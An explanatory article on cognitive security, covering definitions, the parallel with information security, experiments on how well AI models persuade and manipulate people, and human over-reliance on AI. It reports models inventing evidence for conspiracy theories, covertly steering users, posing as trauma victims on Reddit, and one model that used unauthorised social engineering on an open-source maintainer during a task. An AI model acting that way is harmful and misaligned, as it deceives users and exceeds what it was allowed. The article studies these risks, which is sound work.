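# Cognitive security: protecting people from manipulation by AI and over-reliance on it, and whether default LLM councils could help

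## What is cognitive security, and how far is it like information security?

Cognitive security is the protection of people's ability to form beliefs and make decisions without hidden or harmful influence. The name is modelled on information security, the older discipline of protecting data and machines. Cognitive security covers threats as different as wartime propaganda, phone fraud with a cloned voice, and a chatbot that flatters its user into a bad decision. A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a large amount of it, which enables it to answer questions, write prose and argue a case. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that lets people converse with an LLM.

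Influence is not in itself a threat. Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or actions by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, which bypasses their own judgement. *How to Outsmart an AI* (Zeller, 2026) follows the psychologist Robert Cialdini in drawing the line where influence exploits a vulnerability or undermines an informed choice. For example, a chatbot persuades when it recommends a laptop by citing the price and battery life, which the buyer can look up, but manipulates when it invents a sale that ends in ten minutes so that the buyer has no time to check.

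Epistemic dependence means relying on a source for beliefs that a person does not check or can no longer check. Everyone depends on doctors and maps in this way, mostly with good results, but the more a person depends on a source, the more damage a bad source can do. A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it. AI companies choose the defaults for which model answers, how warmly it talks and what it remembers. They could also make an LLM council the default, so that several models answer the same question and the system compares, reviews or merges their answers.

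### Competing definitions

Armed forces use the term "cognitive security" more than anyone else, according to *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of the field by Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025). In the military view, a threat to cognitive security has to come from an enemy. A research laboratory at West Point, the US military academy, defines cognitive security as keeping decisions rational under adversarial conditions. NATO's transformation command uses a similar term, "cognitive resilience", which includes protecting military decisions from manipulation. An article in the NATO magazine *The Three Swords* (2025) describes cognitive attacks as information activities "designed with hostile intent".

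Cognitive warfare, the attacking side of the subject, has no settled meaning either. US law required the Department of War to define it by 31 March 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) reported in September that the department had not published a definition. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* recounts that two researchers in Hamburg, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, complained of "conceptual stretching" in NATO's version of the concept.

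In 2025, Ask and colleagues dropped the military setting and defined cognitive security as a state in which "trusted boundaries" protect the "cognitive assets" of a person, organisation or AI system against every form of unauthorised influence or access. This broad definition helps to mark out a discipline, but Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* that it is much less useful for finding out whether a given person is secure. They instead define cognitive security by behaviour, as the degree to which people use "constructive, veridical information" over other information to reach judgements and decisions in line with the truth. The word "constructive" excludes paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

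Researchers can measure this by checking whether people rate claims correctly, what they then do, and what they pass on to others. These measures can give different results. In a study cited in the 2025 review, people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false, so testing belief alone would have missed part of the problem.

To show that the definition can yield numbers, Allred and colleagues simulated a reader who rates a statement's truth on a scale from 1 to 6. The reader starts with no opinion, so each rating $H$ is equally probable. At every showing of the statement the reader updates by Bayes' rule,

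$$P_{n+1}(H) \propto L(H)\,P_n(H),$$

where $P_n(H)$ is the probability of the rating after $n$ showings and $L(H)$ is how well the statement seems to fit that rating. The researchers tilted $L$ towards "true", because people tend to believe what they hear. Repetition then raises the simulated reader's belief, steeply at first and more slowly later. The curve accounts for 86% of the variation in an earlier experiment on the illusory truth effect, the finding that repeated statements seem truer. The tilt goes in as an assumption, so the fit supports the account of how repetition builds belief and leaves open why people lean towards belief in the first place.

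Under the behavioural definition, someone who accepts whatever an accurate chatbot tells them would score very well, even if they would be helpless against a chatbot that misled them. The definition also can't be applied where there is no truth to align with, as in many questions about what to want or whom to vote for.

Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, defines cognitive security in a way that covers those questions, as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026), an academic position paper, refers to protecting human cognitive processes from "hazardous influence", so whether an influence is a threat depends on whether it is harmful.

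The differences between these definitions matter when, for example, a chatbot praises a weak business plan because its training rewarded agreeable answers, and the user then loses their savings. The military view would not count this as an attack, because there was no enemy. For Ask and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the user authorised the influence by opening the app. Under the behavioural definition it is clearly a failure, since the user gave a worthless signal more weight than the evidence, and the position paper's test of harm suggests the same. Much of what chatbots might do to people resembles this case, which is a good reason to prefer a definition that does not require an attacker.

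Some cybersecurity specialists use "cognitive security" to mean AI, loosely modelled on human thought, that detects intrusions into computer networks, rather than the protection of people's beliefs. *What is Cognitive Security?*, an online primer, notes both meanings.

### Why AI safety researchers took it up

Steinhardt begins with harm that has already happened. Language models are as persuasive as humans on political issues, and extra training for persuasiveness makes them more so. There are many reports of people, some with no history of mental illness, developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Fraudsters used live deepfake video to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff at the engineering firm Arup, and an employee wired them $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

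Most victims so far were already vulnerable: children, old people and people with mental illness. But the Arup employee was an ordinary finance professional, and Steinhardt expects more people to become vulnerable as models improve, in the worst case everybody. He argues that governments, developers and advertisers all have motives to exploit any weakness that appears. He also sees a political opportunity, because child-safety advocates already want chatbots tested and were the main group that blocked a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws. An institution that can test whether a chatbot harms teenagers could later test whether a stronger one can steer adults.

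The argument predicts that what is true of some people will become true of everybody, and the Arup case only partly supports this prediction. The case shows that a competent adult will trust a convincing fake of a colleague, but we need experiments on persuasion to find out whether a machine could talk the same adult out of a considered conviction. The political part of the argument is stronger, since independent testing of chatbots would be worth having even if the prediction turned out to be wrong.

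Steinhardt wants tests that use simulated people, checked against large studies of real ones, along with independent evaluators and clearer liability for harm. One worry is that a good simulation of how people respond to AI is also a good tool for designing AI that influences them. The best reply is that a company with millions of users can already experiment on them, so the simulation adds little for the company but a great deal for an outside evaluator who has no users. That reply works for quick effects. Studying effects that build up over months probably requires following real people, and it is hard to see how to do that ethically if the study might expose them to something that causes delusions.

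The 2026 position paper criticises research on these effects as ad hoc and scattered. It proposes adopting the methods of computer security, which means specifying the attacks, building defences, and agreeing on metrics that show whether either works. *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, by Yin and Heng, describes a similar roadmap from the Stanford task force they direct, with four proposed metrics: conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. Roughly, these would measure whether people change their minds, how long the change lasts, how much they come to rely on the system, and whether anyone can trace the source of the influence.

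### The parallel with information security

Yin and Heng considered other terms, such as "cognitive liberty" and "mental privacy". They chose "security" because it fits technologies that someone may build or adapt with malicious intent, and because security engineers expect to keep finding and fixing flaws.

Information security engineers usually divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) applies this division to the mind, which it treats as a flow of information through perception, attention, memory and reasoning.

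Confidentiality, in computing, means that only authorised people can read the data. The nearest equivalent for a mind is the privacy of a person's traits, such as their fears, habits, loyalties and the hours at which their judgement is poor. Huang and Zhu's example of a breach is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted sender to extract secrets. In their account, an attack on the mind starts with reconnaissance. The attacker learns how the target normally behaves, looks for a weakness, tries something, watches the response and adjusts. So a loss of confidentiality is harmful mostly because of what it lets the attacker do next. Chatbots make this stage easier because, as Yin and Heng point out, people in intimate conversation with an AI product volunteer the material for a psychological profile.

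In information security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data. The counterpart in cognitive security is belief formation, which Huang and Zhu say can be attacked through misinformation and gaslighting. Such attacks exploit ordinary features of thought. People judge by the first figure or impression they receive, and defer to anyone who looks like an authority. They also remember things that never happened. For example, people who study a list of words on one theme tend to recall a related word that was not on the list. A message with well-chosen hints can exploit this tendency to plant a false memory.

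Availability means that a system works when its owner needs it. For a mind, that depends on attention, which is limited. An attacker can flood a network's security staff with false alarms so that they miss the real one. In April 2011, Sony's security staff were busy with a flood of junk traffic against the PlayStation Network while intruders took the personal details of 77 million customers. Two years later, thieves used the same distraction to take 1,295 bitcoins from BIPS, a European payment processor. Attention can also be overwhelmed in public debate. In a newspaper essay on AI and the mind, Ginis and Klein describe campaigns that stir up so much fear and outrage about a few topics that people have no energy left for others.

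This scheme would miss some attacks. A chatbot may invent a reference and present it confidently. Nobody has broken in or stolen anything, and the system is running normally, but the reader now believes something false. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) therefore adds trust and autonomy to the list. Trust here means that people can check a claim before relying on it, and autonomy means that they keep their agency when AI mediates a decision. Aydin devised these additions mainly to protect the reasoning of AI systems, but they apply at least as well to people. In particular, they cover epistemic dependence, which the original three properties miss and in which a person gets accurate answers but can no longer check them.

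In Aydin's experiments, which ran 12,180 trials on seven AI models, prompts that told a model to verify its information made no measurable difference to some models and made others up to 135% more vulnerable. Sensible-looking defences can therefore backfire, so it isn't safe to assume that people can be protected the way servers are patched, or that a warning label or training course will help everyone.

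### Where the parallel fails

Enthusiasts have extended the comparison to the workings of the mind. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) praised K. Melton's scheme, in which rapid unconscious interpretation is a "NeuroCompiler" and deliberate thought is a "Mind Kernel". One reader replied that comparing brains to computers tends to confuse more than it clarifies, though others welcomed the scheme. The labels do little harm, but problems arise when people expect information security's defences to work for minds too.

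A company that loses data usually finds out, but a person whose beliefs someone has tampered with may never know because, according to Yin and Heng, the attack targets the faculties that would notice it. Ginis and Klein similarly observe that missing money is obvious, whereas people whose beliefs have shifted tend to construct a justification afterwards. Software has owners who will pay to defend it once they can see the damage, but human attention has no equivalent owner. When victims report nothing, those who profit from the manipulation face little pressure.

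An administrator can wipe an infected computer and restore it from last night's backup, but no one can do the same with a person's beliefs. People cannot "forget on demand", as Huang and Zhu put it. Psychologists have documented a "continued influence effect", in which a false statement still affects people's judgements after it has been corrected. In their 2025 review, Allred and colleagues report better results for measures that act before or during exposure, such as warnings that a claim may be untrue, or time to deliberate. In a later paper, they add that such measures work unevenly and depend on context. Still, prevention matters more in cognitive security than in computing, where a good recovery plan can make up for a weak defence.

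The hardest difference between cognitive and information security concerns authorisation. A server keeps a list of who may change what, and anyone who acts outside it is an intruder, but a mind has no such list. Ginis and Klein observe that human cognition, unlike software, has no intended function, so it is far less clear where legitimate persuasion stops and exploitation starts. Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, note that diplomacy, sanctions and military force also aim to affect behaviour. Consent does not solve this problem by itself. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms has authorised conversation in general, but can hardly have authorised a tactic that works only while they are unaware of it.

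A related objection to Steinhardt's definition is that people have never controlled their beliefs. They only influence them, as do parents, teachers, friends and advertisers, and they would be worse off if cut off from all these other influences. The objection seems right that "control" is too high a standard, but it does not rule out a weaker one. Under the weaker standard, people should know when someone has designed a message to change their beliefs, and should have some say over how many such messages they receive. A friend arguing with another easily meets this standard, but an organisation that tests thousands of messages on people without their knowledge does not.

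Because the line is unclear, whoever draws it gains power, and governments have already begun to do so. *The Case for Cognitive Rearmament* (Mulgan, 2026) welcomes a new National Centre for Information Defence in the United Kingdom. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) warns that a state that treats the mind as critical infrastructure may monitor its citizens excessively, and that companies may capture the standards. Information security has disputes over surveillance too, but scanning a population for bad beliefs would threaten freedom of thought in a way that scanning a server for malicious code does not.

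### Four sources of danger

Defences depend on who or what is doing the influencing, so it helps to separate the cases.

**Outsiders using AI** include the attackers covered by the military definition and ordinary criminals like those who robbed Arup. In Iran's recent conflict with Israel and the United States, state media and affiliated networks spread deepfakes of invented victories. The New York Times counted more than 110 separate items in two weeks, according to ASIS International (2026). Outsiders can also plant material where someone else's chatbot will read and repeat it, which INCYBER News' *Manipulation des LLM* (2026) treats as a new route of cognitive attack. The effect of all this material on people's views is less certain than its volume. The EU's security research institute, EUISS (2025), calls the full cognitive impact poorly understood, and researchers still dispute whether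 false information works at scale, since it may be only a small part of what most people read.

**The company that runs the model** would be an insider in information security terms, because the user has already given it access. It sets the model's instructions and defaults, and can profit from longer conversations or from steering purchases. In *cognitive security*, Huntley imagines a social network that lets advertisers bid for a better place inside the model itself, but calls the idea "baseless speculation". If it happened, ordinary users would have trouble telling paid recommendations from honest ones.

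**The model itself.** Training can produce behavior that neither the company nor any outsider asked for. It may be as mild as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, but in a severe case a model would deceive or blackmail people for its own ends. Ginis and Klein point out that Anthropic did not explicitly train its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in software, and that this skill emerged as the model got better at coding and reasoning in general. They conclude that persuasive skill must be growing in the same way. That is a reasonable suspicion, but they infer it from a different skill.

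**Slow harm that nobody intends.** A recommendation system that selects for attention can change what people believe over years without anyone planning it. Even an honest and accurate chatbot can do harm if people rely on it so much that they stop practising their own judgement. Huang and Zhu would call much of this a matter of cognitive reliability, their term for how well people and machines perform together when no one is attacking. But reliability also affects security, because people whose judgement has weakened through disuse are easier to manipulate. Slow harm is the hardest of the four to attribute to AI, because it builds up over many conversations while other causes are also at work. For example, Mulgan cites falling school test scores among the signs of cognitive decline, but those scores peaked in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots therefore cannot have started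 the fall, though they may have added to it since.

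## How well can AI systems change people's beliefs?

Researchers have measured directly how well AI systems persuade people. In the usual experiment, a participant rates a claim or a policy from 0 to 100, chats by text with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rates it again. A control group chats about something neutral, and the difference between the two groups is the effect.

Most of these researchers report effects in percentage points. A participant who goes from 40 to 50 on the scale has moved ten points. When the outcome is an action such as signing a petition, the effect is the change in the percentage of people who do it, so a rise from 20% to 30% is also ten points. Other researchers use standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people's answers differed at the start. The same change is therefore larger in standard deviations when a group's members started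 with similar views.

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of its research, comprising dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest of these studies, in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. According to AISI, the discussions covered more than 700 issues. Opinions moved by about 10 points on average, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, depending on the model. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with facts. Tailoring the replies to a person's views and background did little, despite years of worry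 about political microtargeting.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment in *Nature*, conducted during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to chat with a model that backed one of the leading candidates. The chats changed people's preferences, and Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects were several times as large as those of typical political ads. Here too, the models persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence.

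### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who argue competitively or professionally. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the first three dealt with opinions on British policy. As an incentive, the best human experts could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand.

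| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. Limiting a model to human speed and length made far more difference than the coaching, and reduced its lead over the coached debaters to zero.

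The models say more than a top debater, but they do not seem to argue better sentence for sentence. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's beliefs moved. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contribute. Thirteen averages is a small sample, and the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it's hard to say how much each matters.

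In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about real donations from fractions of a pound. The canvassers also had to type instead of talking to people face to face.

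Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is a real political act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share who signed rose from about 21% to about 40% after a chat of roughly ten minutes.

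Most of the change in opinion wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They also gave people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, and found no remaining effect from either the model or the canvassers. One conversation does not appear to change many people's beliefs for good, though a shift that lasts a week can still decide a vote or a purchase.

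### Does the truth have an advantage?

A persuasive model would be welcome if it were much better at arguing for true things than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

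In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o. Its safeguards made no visible difference. It promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against.

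The truth did produce more of the very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Lies more often persuaded people that the theory might be true, while the truth more often made them abandon it.

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the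 other 85%, the model did promote the theory, but with about two thirds of its former effect.

When instructed to be accurate, the model argued for conspiracy theories by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The share of false claims in its arguments dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, but a model can still pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that explains them. Telling a model to be accurate is therefore an easy and useful way to reduce false statements, but it only partly protects people from false impressions. It also depends on whoever writes the instructions wanting the model to be accurate.

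The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four of the most advanced models then available. This time the researchers explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
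| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. This shows that a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three models in the table show that companies often hadn't done so. More lying did not mean more persuasion, since Claude shifted people's beliefs at least as far as Gemini did with less than half the share of false claims.

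Corrections worked better than research on the continued influence of misinformation would suggest. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants in the pro-conspiracy group that the model had misled them, and a second chat rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and with an admission of deception, and someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get either.

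People were also more careful about what they would pass on than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and said whether they would share them. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from one of the three compliant models raised that proportion by 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance.

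Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### Advice with a hidden aim

The model in the conspiracy experiments argued openly for its side, whereas *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that pretended to help. The study gave 233 participants imaginary dilemmas about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that would make them dependent on it or blaming themselves for a quarrel. One group consulted a neutral assistant, a second consulted an assistant secretly instructed to promote a harmful option, and a third consulted one that had the same hidden aim and was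 also given psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the personal dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the paper reports 62.3% versus 35.8% in its abstract but 61.4% versus 28.3% in its results section, so the gap is either about 27 or about 33 percentage points. The extra tactics did not raise these rates. A company would need only to instruct a model to get such an effect, without any expertise in psychology.

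These effects are very large, and there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. The 233 participants were divided into six small groups of about 39 each. Nobody spent their own money or faced the consequences of a quarrel. Many people also chose a harmful purchase even after talking to the neutral assistant, so their preferences can't have been very firm.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to discuss the subject on which the model was meant to influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to influence users. The researchers built a service like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people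 to three groups.

For eight weeks, the stealth group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of stealth moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on the participants' five-point scale, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. The larger shift is about 12% of the scale's length, close to the 10 to 14 points that AISI's researchers found on theirs, so the laboratory effect appeared again in this sample. The effects look less similar in standard deviations, because Costello and colleagues had picked people who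 all started near the middle, so their 13.6 points came to 1.19 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also counted how many people would have voted for a payment of $1,500 a month. The overt conversation changed that share by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign changed it by 1, with a margin of error that includes zero.

One cause of the gap is that there were few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. Rarity can't explain the whole gap, though. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive an argument at 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive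 conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

The stealth conversations contained little argument. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. The researchers also measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas a stealth argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, though the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data. The opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded so much that the overt effect here would probably have shrunk too, so surveying both groups later would have been a fairer comparison.

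Users whom the chatbot covertly tried to persuade were slightly more likely to rate it as biased and as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could notice a change by regularly asking it the same questions.

The experiment tested one chatbot on one policy. Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Other features made it harder. The chatbot had instructions to be restrained, nobody had trained the underlying models to persuade, and the users knew they were in a study.

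The result also concerns politics, a subject that users seldom raise. Elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy, or whether to leave a partner, has already given it a chance to influence the decision. Sabour and colleagues' participants were in that position, so they would not have been protected by a lack of such chances. Nobody has yet run an eight-week experiment of this sort on shopping or personal advice, where it would be more worrying and harder to justify ethically.

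### The dispute over real-world influence

The main writers in this debate accept the laboratory results but disagree about how persuasive AI is in ordinary life. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a language model can persuade one voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign but would not transform elections.

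Tadepalli goes further and sees no evidence that AI persuasion has worked in politics. Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more. Foreign propagandists did badly too. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none drew much engagement from a real audience.

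Parts of this case are weak. The experiments did not test ads, AI-generated or otherwise, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI may also have caught only the clumsy influence operations. The reply rate is better evidence because it measures the shortage of attention directly, but an hour is a demanding threshold when AISI's conversations took a median of 14 minutes.

Linch agrees that real-world effects are small and gives them more weight than the experiments. On a broad definition of persuasion, which includes deception and building relationships, Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. But Linch also suspects that ethical experiments understate what models can do, and gives the example of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In OpenAI's own tests, paid raters put GPT-4o's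 arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the same model to post on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The model also lied freely, posing as a rape victim on one account and a trauma counsellor on another. The two percentiles measure different things, so we can't use the gap between them to estimate how much the lying helped. The forum's readers have also volunteered their attention, which Simon and Tadepalli say is normally missing.

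Linch (December 2026) argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders, so today's small effects are a poor guide to the risk. Linch compares AI with great politicians, diplomats and founders of religions, whose influence comes from relationships and movements built over years. If that is the right comparison, a 14-minute chat doesn't test the dangerous skill, and its results shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone very much. But this is a forecast, with little direct evidence for it so far.

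Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify who is persuading. Tadepalli's examples are campaigns, foreign governments and fake accounts, outsiders who must first get people to listen, and Tadepalli explicitly excludes an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, as does the model itself. Their influence is limited by the factors that Velez and colleagues encountered: how often the subject comes up, how much the chatbot can say about it without arousing suspicion, and what happens when users notice. These factors limit covert political campaigning much more than advice that users ask for.

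### Which of these results concern manipulation?

Strictly speaking, manipulation requires deception or exploiting a weakness, and many of these experiments involved neither. The donation appeals and the overt conversation about basic income were persuasion, since participants could tell that someone was arguing with them and could refuse. Most of the conversations in AISI's work were also persuasion, at least in form.

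People can't realistically check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so they may not have been able to inspect the reasons they were given. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. People are no better protected against false claims that a model makes by mistake than against false claims meant to manipulate them.

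When the model argued for conspiracy theories, it manipulated people wherever it invented evidence or misled them with true statements. Yet in the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it, and they came away trusting AI more.

Sabour and colleagues' trial is the clearest case, because the assistants hid their aim from people who had come for help. Between 76% and 87% of participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful. Only 13% to 29% of those with purchases to make, and 8% to 10% of those with personal dilemmas, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers did not ask about motives, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them.

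Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot also counts as manipulation, even where its arguments were sound, because it concealed that it was pursuing an aim of its own. The best evidence on manipulation therefore comes from a small trial that found large effects on imaginary choices and a large trial that found tiny effects on one political opinion. In both, as in the conspiracy experiments, a person had told the model what to do, so it is much less clear how well a model would manipulate people on its own initiative. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used unauthorized social engineering to try to get malicious code past the maintainer of an open-source project. This shows that a model may attempt manipulation without instructions, but a single incident can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

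## What happens when people rely on AI for their judgements?

AI can make people's beliefs and decisions worse even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's knowledge, as a patient relies on a doctor. It is reasonably safe as long as something would reveal that the source is unreliable. The patient might notice that the pills aren't working, or ask a second doctor. Dependence becomes dangerous when a person has no such check left, because they can no longer tell when an answer is wrong.

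Psychologists call it "cognitive offloading" when someone gives a tool a defined task and stays in charge of the reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) notes that people have always done this, and that it has often reorganised their thinking without weakening it. According to the paper, the danger lies in handing over evaluation as well. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases where people form and uphold their beliefs through an AI system. A person who asks a chatbot whether the government is to blame for inflation, and not just what the inflation rate is, has delegated a judgement as well as a search.

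Relying on AI for judgements can cause harm in four ways. People may accept wrong answers without checking them, lose the skills needed to check them, hear their own views repeated back to them, or all end up with the same views.

### Accepting answers unchecked

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

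In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Each answer came with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

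| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, with payment and instant feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were already tempting, and people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who saw more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

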